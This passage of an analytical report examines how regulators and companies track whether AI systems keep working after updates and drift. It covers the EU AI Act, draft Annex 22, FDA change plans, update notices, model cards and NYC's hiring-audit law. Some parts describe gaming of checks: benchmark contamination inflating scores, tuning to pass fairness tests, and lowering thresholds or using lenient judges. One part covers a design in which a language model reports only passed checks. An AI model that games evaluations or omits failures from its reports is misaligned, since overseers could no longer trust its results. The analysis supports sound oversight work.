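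If 92% of all applicants would repay, the bank's overall rejection rate for good applicants rises only from 10% to 10.5%. The repayment records don't show even that increase, because they leave out rejected applicants.

The monitoring duty in Article 72 is the most likely to reveal the problem. The Act's requirements include precautions against bias, and the instructions for use must describe performance for specific groups where appropriate, so a good monitoring plan would compare groups. But the provider needs figures from the bank, and Article 72 says only that deployers "may" supply data. The bank meets its own monitoring duty by following the financial governance rules, which may focus on losses.

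If the bank used its permission under Article 4a, it could find a warning sign quickly. Suppose the model still approves 60 of the 400 minority applicants who would default. The group's approval rate then falls from 84% to 75%. Detecting this drop takes about 300 of the group's applications before the change and 300 after it, by the sample-size formula used earlier. The bank receives that many in just over three weeks.

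The approval rate might have fallen because the new applicants are riskier, not because the model has got worse. To find out, the bank could check whether the address records caused the fall, or approve a few randomly chosen applicants whom the model rejects. None of these laws requires the bank to run such an experiment.

An incident report is unlikely to be the first step. The Commission's draft guidance gives a wrongly denied loan as an example of indirect harm, and it treats a scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region as a reportable infringement. Here the model still approves most of the minority's good applicants. The provider could argue that this is a drop in accuracy rather than exclusion, while a regulator could reply that doubling one ethnic group's wrongful rejections is large-scale discrimination. In either case, someone has to measure the gap before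 the 15-day reporting period begins.

At an American bank, SR 26-2 would encourage outcomes analysis, which is the right kind of check but might not reveal this problem. It relies on the same incomplete repayment records, and US lenders usually may not record applicants' ethnicity. The guidance also defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, and losing 460 good customers out of more than 80,000 would barely affect a bank's profits. Fair-lending law separately forbids discrimination, but an examiner or a rejected applicant would need evidence of it.

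In Europe, an equality body could ask the market surveillance authority for the bank's and the provider's documents, a power the Omnibus clarified. The authority must obtain them from the companies if necessary. But if neither company has compared approval rates or errors between groups, the documents will not contain the figures that would reveal the problem.

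## When does a changed system need to be approved again?

Suppose the provider of the bank's credit model learns that the model rejects too many good applicants from one group. The provider can refit the model on recent cases, but the refitted model is not the one it tested before release. If it keeps the old model, it relies on test results that no longer show how well the model works on current applicants. Regulators who require a new approval for every update discourage repairs, but requiring none allows untested versions into use.

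Draft European rules for medicine factories allow only fixed models in critical uses. The FDA lets medical device makers get some changes approved in advance. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a large, unforeseen change.

### Frozen models in medicine factories

Medicine manufacturers must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), a set of rules on running and checking production. In 2025 the European Commission and PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, consulted on *Annex 22*, a draft set of GMP rules for AI. It covers critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Under the draft, models in these uses should be static (they do not learn while in use) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output). They should not be generative AI or large language models.

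A factory can still replace a static model with a newer one. Before it installs a camera system that rejects cracked vials, for example, the factory has to show that the system works at least as well as the inspection process it replaces. From then on, staff must document any change to the model, the system around it, the process or the vials, and decide whether to retest. They must fully justify any decision not to retest.

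The draft requires the factory to regularly monitor both the model's performance and drift in its inputs, because even a frozen model can become less accurate. If the lamp above the conveyor dims, for example, the model receives darker pictures and may miss more cracks. A new lamp would fix that, but if the vial supplier switches to a different kind of glass, the factory may need to refit the model and test it again.

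A model can also fail because someone starts using it in a new place. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, Bhandari describes a client's tool that rated the seriousness of production faults and was trained on data from a factory that made sterile products. At a packaging site, where words it relied on, such as "sterile", were missing, the tool rated every fault low or medium, including some that should have been high. Staff approved the ratings because each looked plausible on its own, and noticed the pattern only when they compared several months of ratings by site. The client now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on.

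Determinism is a weak guide to a model's safety, since a deterministic model repeats its mistakes. Engineers can also make a language model deterministic, as Thinking Machines did, but the draft would still exclude it. A better reason for caution is that testers can check only a tiny fraction of the texts a language model can accept and produce.

The exclusion may not remain in the final text. According to GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations*, many respondents to the consultation opposed a blanket ban on technologies such as language models and wanted rules that depend on the risk of each use. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is still considering the responses, and on 30 June and 1 July 2026 it held a workshop on how the rules could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models. In February, EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 comments and expected to publish the final text by the end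 of the year. By June, the expected date had moved to early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a regulators' meeting. Annex 22 was still a draft in November.

### Changes approved in advance

A medical device maker normally needs the FDA's permission again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law lets the maker get that permission in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts, and the 2025 version keeps them.

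The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether the updates will be automatic, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

The modification protocol explains how the maker will carry out each change. It covers four things:

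- **Data:** how the maker will collect new cases and keep those used for testing separate from those used for training.
- **Retraining:** what the maker will alter, and what will prompt it to retrain, such as a certain amount of new data or observed drift.
- **Testing:** which results the new version must achieve. If it fails and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker records this and does not release the change.
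- **Release:** how the maker will install the update, inform users and monitor the device afterwards.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

The FDA illustrates this with hypothetical devices, including one that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within a fixed margin of the original version's. Suppose the original catches 90% of episodes and the margin is 2 percentage points. The maker can then release a new version without another submission if it raises significantly fewer false alarms and the test rules out a sensitivity below 88%. If the true sensitivity is unchanged, the sample-size formula used earlier gives about 3,500 episodes for each version, or fewer if both versions run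 on the same patients. A small company may struggle to collect that many.

Measuring the margin from the original version matters because five updates could lower sensitivity from 90% to 80% if each version only had to come within 2 points of the previous one.

The permission covers only the changes and methods the maker described in advance. In the same example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker needs a new submission to advertise this, because the plan did not mention it. In another example, a maker carries out a planned change to ventilator software but has to determine the correct answers by a different method from the one in its protocol, so it also needs a new submission.

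The FDA wrote in 2024 that most of the submissions it had reviewed with these plans were for machine-learning devices, but it gave no count, so it is hard to say how many makers use them. The FDA also does not treat it as a deviation if a maker never carries out the changes listed in its plan, so a company with permission to retrain can leave an ageing model in place.

### Re-assessment after a substantial modification

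Once the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a provider will need a new assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes two kinds. One is a change to the system's intended purpose, for example if a tool that advised doctors starts to make decisions itself. The other is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements, such as an update that makes the system materially less accurate.

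The Act also allows advance approval of some changes. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This resembles the FDA's plan, except that the FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale. In Europe, most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so they will also approve their own lists of future changes.

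They will also have to judge unplanned changes themselves, at least at first. The Act sets no error rate, so it is unclear whether a fall in accuracy from 92% to 91% affects compliance. A series of small changes is even harder to judge. If ten updates each lower accuracy by half a point, none of them looks substantial, but together they lower it by five points. Comparing each version with the one originally assessed, as in the FDA's intensive-care example, would reveal the total drop.

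### When the product has not changed

The table compares how the three sets of rules deal with different sources of change.

| What happens | Draft Annex 22 | FDA change plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker retrains the model | The factory retests or justifies not doing so | No new submission if the plan covers the change and the tests succeed | New assessment if the change was unforeseen and affects compliance |
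| The cases change but the model does not | The factory has to monitor performance and inputs | No new submission, though drift can prompt planned retraining | No new assessment, though monitoring duties apply |
| A supplier changes the underlying model | The factory has to evaluate the change | Probably a new submission if the change is significant and not in the plan | Depends on the effect on compliance |

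In the situation in the second row, a maker that wants to avoid the work of a new approval has a reason to leave a less accurate version in use. Suppose hospitals upgrade their scanners and a diagnostic tool's error rate rises from 8% to 14%. Neither the American nor the European rules require a new approval, because the tool hasn't changed. A retrained version that cuts the rate to 9% may need one. The EU's monitoring duties should reveal the rise, but the original assessment doesn't expire at any particular error rate.

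Regulators could reasonably argue that they cannot repeat an approval every time a hospital buys a scanner. But the original approval could set a limit, for example by requiring the maker to retrain or withdraw the tool if its measured error rate exceeds 10%. This would work only where the correct answers become known soon enough to measure the rate.

The third row depends on somebody knowing about the change. Under the draft Annex 22, the factory must have and review the documentation even if a supplier trained the model. That is hard for a hosted model that the supplier can change without notice. EMA's 2026 workshop programme, *Good manufacturing practice*, includes questions for experts about how to keep suppliers' changes visible in cloud-based AI and how safeguards can remain effective when the underlying model changes. A device maker has a similar problem. Its change plan can include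 a switch to a newer language model, with tests that the newer model must pass, but the maker cannot run those tests before an unannounced switch. It needs a contract that gives it advance notice and lets it keep the old version until testing is complete.

### A better version with new mistakes

An update can pass every overall test and still introduce new errors. Suppose a hospital runs the old and new versions of a diagnostic tool on the same 1,000 cases. The old version is wrong on 100 and the new one on 80, but the old version got 50 of those 80 right.

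| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The error rate has fallen by only two points, but 120 answers have changed, 70 from wrong to right and 50 from right to wrong. The new version may not be better. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

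The new errors matter because doctors learn where a tool tends to fail. Suppose they have learned to double-check the kinds of cases that the old version gets wrong, and they catch 80 of its 100 errors. The other 20 affect patients. After the update, they still catch 24 of the 30 errors that both versions make, but they catch only 10 of the 50 new ones because they have had no reason to doubt the tool on those cases. Now 46 errors affect patients, more than twice as many as before, although the tool's total errors have fallen from 100 to 80.

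One remedy is to make the new version more compatible with the old one, so that it keeps more of the old one's right answers. In this example it keeps 850 out of 900, or 94%. A developer could raise this share by adding an extra penalty in training for each mistake on a case the old version got right. But the model may then correct fewer of the old version's errors. Ferrario and Hatherley cite a 2019 paper by Gagan Bansal and colleagues on this trade-off between performance and compatibility.

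Suppose the more compatible version corrects only 30 of the old errors but adds only 15 new ones, leaving 85 in total. For the table, assume also that doctors catch 80% of familiar errors and 20% of new ones, and that they eventually learn to catch 80% of all errors again.

| Version | Errors by the tool | Errors that affect patients at first | Errors that affect patients once doctors have adapted |
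|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | – | 20 |
| New | 80 | 46 | 16 |
| New and more compatible | 85 | 26 | 17 |

The more compatible version at first spares 20 more patients per 1,000 cases than the other version, but one fewer per 1,000 once doctors have adapted. If adapting takes 1,000 cases, the more compatible version is the better choice unless the hospital will use it for more than 20,000 cases after that. If updates arrive before doctors have adapted to the last one, they may never achieve the results in the final column.

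Developers have to measure compatibility against answers that are correct now. When treatment guidelines change, some of the old version's correct answers become wrong, and a new version should not preserve them.

### Why users cannot tell what changed

Joshua Hatherley introduced the term "update opacity" in 2025 for cases in which even expert users cannot tell why a model now gives a different answer to the same input. This differs from the more familiar problem of explaining a single answer, because a doctor may get a reasonable explanation of today's answer and still not know why last month's was different.

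Ferrario and Hatherley think that users need to understand enough about the change to decide how far to rely on the new answers, but don't need a full account of the model's workings. A doctor may lack this understanding because nobody recorded the relevant information, because it is in a technical file they never see, or because they have no time to read it.

Their main example is an invented tool that advises emergency doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer them to a specialist centre, or monitor them. After eight months, the hospitals' CT scanners get new firmware, and the provider retrains the model on recent scans. Its overall performance improves slightly, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate symptoms, and its advice changes more often in borderline cases. The AI Act does not require a new assessment for any of these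 changes.

Suppose that, four days after the update, a doctor who does not know about it decides not to transfer an elderly patient. The patient should have been transferred, and gets worse. The provider can show that the tool stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when it introduced the tool, but neither can show that the doctor knew how the tool's behaviour had changed.

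The same confusion can arise between hospitals. The FDA's change plans can allow updates that differ from site to site. In the agency's ventilator example, only some sites get the retrained model. A doctor who works at two hospitals could then get different advice about similar patients from two copies of the same product.

### Which changes to announce

People stop reading notices when every change is announced, just as they start ignoring alarms that are constantly false. If a hospital uses 20 AI tools and each is updated monthly, its doctors receive 240 notices a year, of which perhaps 12 affect their decisions.

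Ferrario and Hatherley therefore propose a threshold. The provider measures several properties of the system at release, *m*(0), and again after each update, *m*(t). It notifies users if

distance between *m*(0) and *m*(t) > ε

where ε is a limit that suits the particular use. A simple distance is the sum of the absolute changes. Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, and the share of patients over 75 for whom the tool recommends transfer rises from 30% to 38%. The distance is 2 + 8 = 10 points, so a limit of 5 would trigger a notice.

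The result depends on what the provider measures. If it had tracked only accuracy, the distance would have been 2 points and nobody would have been told about the update. The transfer rate can also stay the same when the tool's recommendations change, if it starts recommending transfer for some patients and stops recommending it for the same number of others. Counting the cases where the two versions disagree would reveal this change.

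Comparing each update with the original release detects small changes that add up, but it misses an update that restores the original behaviour. If that happens after a year of changes, the measured distance is zero and users get no notice, even though the tool is now very different from the one they are used to. Comparing each update with the last version users were told about would detect both kinds of change.

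The provider also has a reason to set the limit high, because notices about changed behaviour can worry customers. Under the proposal, the provider must record its decision not to announce an update and remains responsible for that decision. An auditor could then check whether the limit was reasonable.

Doctors, managers and auditors need different notices. In the stroke example, the doctor's screen would show a short message that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before, with a link to a comparison. Managers would get a summary, and auditors a full technical record. Ferrario and Hatherley also want users or their organisations to acknowledge the notice, so that a later investigation can establish who knew about the change.

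An acknowledgement is poor evidence that someone understood a message. A busy doctor may acknowledge a notice without reading it, and the hospital may then blame the doctor for an error that the update caused. Even a doctor who reads the notice learns only that the system's advice may differ, not whether the new advice is better. A few example cases showing both versions' answers and the correct diagnosis would be more useful. Ferrario and Hatherley leave testing the effect of different notices on decisions to future research.

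Providers can also reduce the number of notices by combining routine updates. Four releases a year instead of twelve would give doctors three months to get used to each version, although urgent fixes would still have to go out immediately.

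## Does documentation show that a system still works?

Outsiders who want to know whether a system works usually start with its documents. A customer reads the product description, and a regulator asks for the technical file. Compliance is documentation-led when a company relies mainly on such records to show that it follows the rules.

### What documents are good for

The best argument for documentation is that it preserves the baseline needed to measure drift. A hospital that recorded the share of cases its sepsis model caught at release, the kinds of patients in that test and the definition of sepsis used can repeat the measurement. The definition matters because differences in it largely explained the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's.

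A written statement of a system's intended use also helps people judge when to stop using it. The factory tool that rated faults on a packaging line was trained only on data from a sterile site, and a clear statement of this would have given staff a reason to test the tool before relying on it.

Documentation also makes it possible to hold somebody responsible. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them high-impact, far more than courts could investigate from scratch. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each system they use in official decisions, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. A person who was refused a benefit could then ask which version handled the case and whether anyone had tested it on similar cases.

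The most common document is the model card, a short description of how developers trained and tested a model, what it is for and where it fails. A datasheet is a similar description of a dataset, including who collected the data and how. A technical file is a much longer record that regulators can demand, for example under the EU AI Act.

### How much developers write down

The largest study of model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It covered the 74,970 models on the sharing site Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The study used software to identify the sections of each card by keywords.

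| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2% | 9% |

Most developers described how they built a model but not how well it worked. Model cards may have improved since then. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation measures in more than 90 of 100 sampled Hugging Face cards, although the two studies chose and scored their cards differently.

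The largest developers have become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclose 100 items of information, such as a log of changes to the model. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers replaced many items and added companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that they also raised the standard for several items. But some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs, one of the three top scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

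The companies were especially secretive about how people use their models after release and what effects this has, which an outsider would need to know to notice drift. The index measures only disclosure, so IBM's score of 95 does not mean its model works better than one from a company that scored 14.

### The file describes an earlier version

In Med Device Online, Bhandari recalls opening a validation file in which every test was complete and every signature current. The model had been retrained twice since the company approved the plan, and nobody had recorded either change. The staff had followed the rules they were taught, but the file no longer described the system in use.

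Dussert uses the term "compliance fiction" for the belief that a system that complied when it was assessed still complies later. More frequent assessments reduce the problem but do not remove it. If a company retrains a model every month and audits it once a year, 11 of the 12 versions go into use without an audit. If the report includes a version number and date, readers can at least see whether it covers the version in use. These details do not help when the model has stayed the same but the cases it handles have changed.

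### A complete file can be wrong

An inspector can quickly see whether a developer filled in every section of a form, but checking whether the contents are true takes much longer. Liang and colleagues found that about 85% of the environmental sections they examined matched text from automatic model-building tools. The emissions figures in those sections may well be right, but a filled-in section is poor evidence that a developer thought about the subject.

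A developer can also report a test result accurately and still mislead readers. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and 200 of them were in the model's training data. The model gets all 200 right, plus 560 of the other 800. The developer accurately reports a score of 76%, but the model got only 70% of the questions it hadn't seen in training right. A reader could discover this if the developer measured and published the overlap. None of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored disclosed the overlap adequately.

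### The authors choose what to test

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or recommends job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the results are public.

The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each race and gender group, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains:

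impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law does not require the employer to act on a low ratio. A high ratio does not show that the tool works, because a tool that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 for every group.

Auditors decide much of the rest. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules do not settle how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect, or whether they examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Employers may also lack the necessary data, because many do not record applicants' race and gender, as PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports.

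Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. This does not prove that the others broke the law, because an employer may publish nothing if it uses no such tool or thinks its tool falls outside the definition. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in discrimination cases. Employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

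A later search found more audits, but still not many. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for all public audits up to November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a public audit.

The city did little to find the missing reports. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city agency's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had found one problem in a review of 32 companies. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors found 17 possible violations the agency had missed. The agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).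 The agency has since agreed to most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

An inspector who starts from published documents will mostly examine the employers that cooperate. The city has a similar problem with its own software. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes another state audit, which noted that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools, but that number does not show how many tools agencies left unreported.

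### When paperwork replaces the work

The best-known warning about safety files comes from aviation. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Between 2001 and 2005 the manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case, a file meant to show that an aircraft is acceptably safe.

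The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the crash for the government. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), his report, found that the people responsible for the file had treated the work as a formality because they assumed the aircraft was safe after 30 years of flying. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and the independent adviser did not stop this. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

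The review therefore supports both sides. The file gave people false confidence, but the analysis it was supposed to record could have saved 14 lives. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep such files but make them shorter, clearer and focused on the main risks.

The same thing could happen with AI. Experts need 83 hours to check 1,000 chatbot replies. Those hours could easily go into a technical file instead, and a manager who has to pass an inspection may prefer the file. Caputo warns of "defensive documentation" as one of the burdens that grow as procedures are added. US regulators needed three years and a 200-page preamble to change a single number in an air-quality standard. A short document takes far less work. Liang and colleagues report that a detailed model card took about 40 minutes to write on average, although the tests it describes would take much longer.

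### Has documentation improved anything?

Liang and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on what documentation does. In two batches, they added detailed model cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. They compared downloads in the three weeks before and after, and used 92 similar models as a comparison group. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by about 2%, the same as in the comparison group, though the researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect. Weekly downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29%, with no significant change in the comparison group.

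Even if the increase is real, more downloads are not evidence of safer use, because a good card should sometimes persuade people not to use a model. The experiment did not measure whether users chose more suitable models or made fewer mistakes with them.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using hiring software because of the New York law, even though the city was not enforcing it. If those tools were biased, applicants benefited. But an employer might have given up a fair tool to avoid the audit and gone back to recruiters who were more biased.

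The evidence that records help outsiders check a system is clearer. Chauvin and colleagues detected a model switch at Together AI, and the company's public changelog confirmed it. Their suspicions about four other providers remained unconfirmed.

### Replacing files with live evidence

Some researchers want to replace static files with evidence that updates itself. Dussert proposes continuous scoring. The operator of a chatbot chooses criteria, such as transparency and privacy, and gives each a weight and a minimum score. Model judges then grade the chatbot's answers. If transparency has a weight of 60% and privacy 40%, a model that scores 0.9 and 0.6 gets

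0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78

If the minimum for privacy is 0.7, the software stops using this model for that task despite its good overall score. A model whose scores fall too far after release goes into quarantine until someone re-evaluates it.

The scores depend on how accurate the judges are. Dussert tested four small judges on yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would be right half the time. When results were averaged over three question orders, none of the four met Dussert's own standard of 70% agreement with the reference answers. Assigning each criterion to its best judge raised agreement to 72.6%, but Dussert chose those judges using the same 49 prepared cases, so the figure is probably too high. Dussert has not yet tested whether the software detects drift in real use.

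*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes certificates that expire, like the approvals that allow an aircraft to fly. A system would get scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment with its intended goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. It could operate only if every score reached a threshold set for its field and jurisdiction. Regulators could revoke the certificate after a serious incident or a change in the system, and insurers could refuse to cover systems without one.

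An expiry date is an improvement, because the owner has to produce new evidence or stop. The quality of that evidence is less certain, since Saparning's list of acceptable evidence includes model cards, test reports and monitoring plans, so the certificate would still rest on documents. Each document would get a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. Saparning argues that this would expose fake audits. It would expose later changes to an honest audit, but not an audit that was false from the start, because the file would still match its hash.

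*AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) describes software that keeps compliance records automatically. The software connects to a company's cloud services and checks their settings, such as whether stored data is encrypted. In a test on one company workspace in April 2026, it found a custom AI model in use that was missing from the company's register. Records based on what staff report could easily have missed it.

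But most of these checks look at settings. The software can show that a company has set up tests of its chatbot's answers without showing that the answers are right.

The software's reporting is more worrying, because a language model is designed to write the compliance report from passed checks only. In the test, only two of the eight connected services, a payment service and a web host, passed outright. A report based on those two would have left out a publicly accessible, unencrypted storage folder. Staff would still see the failure in their own task list, but a customer or board member who read only the report would not.

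Bandara and colleagues did not follow this rule in their own test, where they gave the language model the failed checks too. Because the model had those checks, its report was useful and correctly named the open folder as one of the two most urgent problems.

The table compares who would control each kind of evidence.

| Proposal | Who sets the thresholds | Who can inspect the raw data | What trials exist |
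|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous scores (Dussert) | The operator | The operator, on its own machines | 49 prepared cases |
| Expiring certificates (Saparning) | Regulators | Regulators, insurers and courts would get an audit package | None reported |
| Automatic records (Bandara and colleagues) | Mainly the software's designers | Auditors can export the results of checks, but the software does not collect the AI's answers | One run on one workspace |

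Dussert keeps the data on the operator's own machines for a good reason, to protect privacy, but this means an outsider has to trust the operator's scores much as they would its documentation.

### Why live figures still need documents

Companies can manipulate live figures too. An operator that sets its own thresholds can lower the minimum for privacy from 0.7 to 0.6, which returns the model in the earlier example to use without any improvement. The operator could also switch to a more lenient judge. Saparning acknowledges the general problem and gives the example of a classifier that developers tune to pass a fairness test but that still discriminates indirectly. Requiring a system to pass on five scores and letting regulators change the thresholds both make manipulation harder, but a developer who knows all five tests can prepare for them.

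The team also has to document what a figure means. Suppose a dashboard shows that 94% of a chatbot's answers are correct every month for a year, but in June the team stopped sampling Spanish conversations, where errors were rising. A reader could find this out only from a written description of the sample and a record of the change.

Saparning's own formula shows that a score can easily be ambiguous. The paper defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, but approves a system only if every score is high enough. Taken literally, this rule would reject a harmless system because its risk score is too low. A high score is presumably meant to indicate low risk, but a regulator would need that stated explicitly before using the score to shut down a hospital's software.

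A documented baseline is most useful when an outsider can test it on recent cases. Suppose a company's file gives an error rate of 4%, and an auditor has experts check 300 random cases from the past month. If the rate is still 4%, the auditor should find about 12 errors, and would find 24 or more by chance only about once in a thousand such audits. This check requires both the documented rate and access to recent cases.
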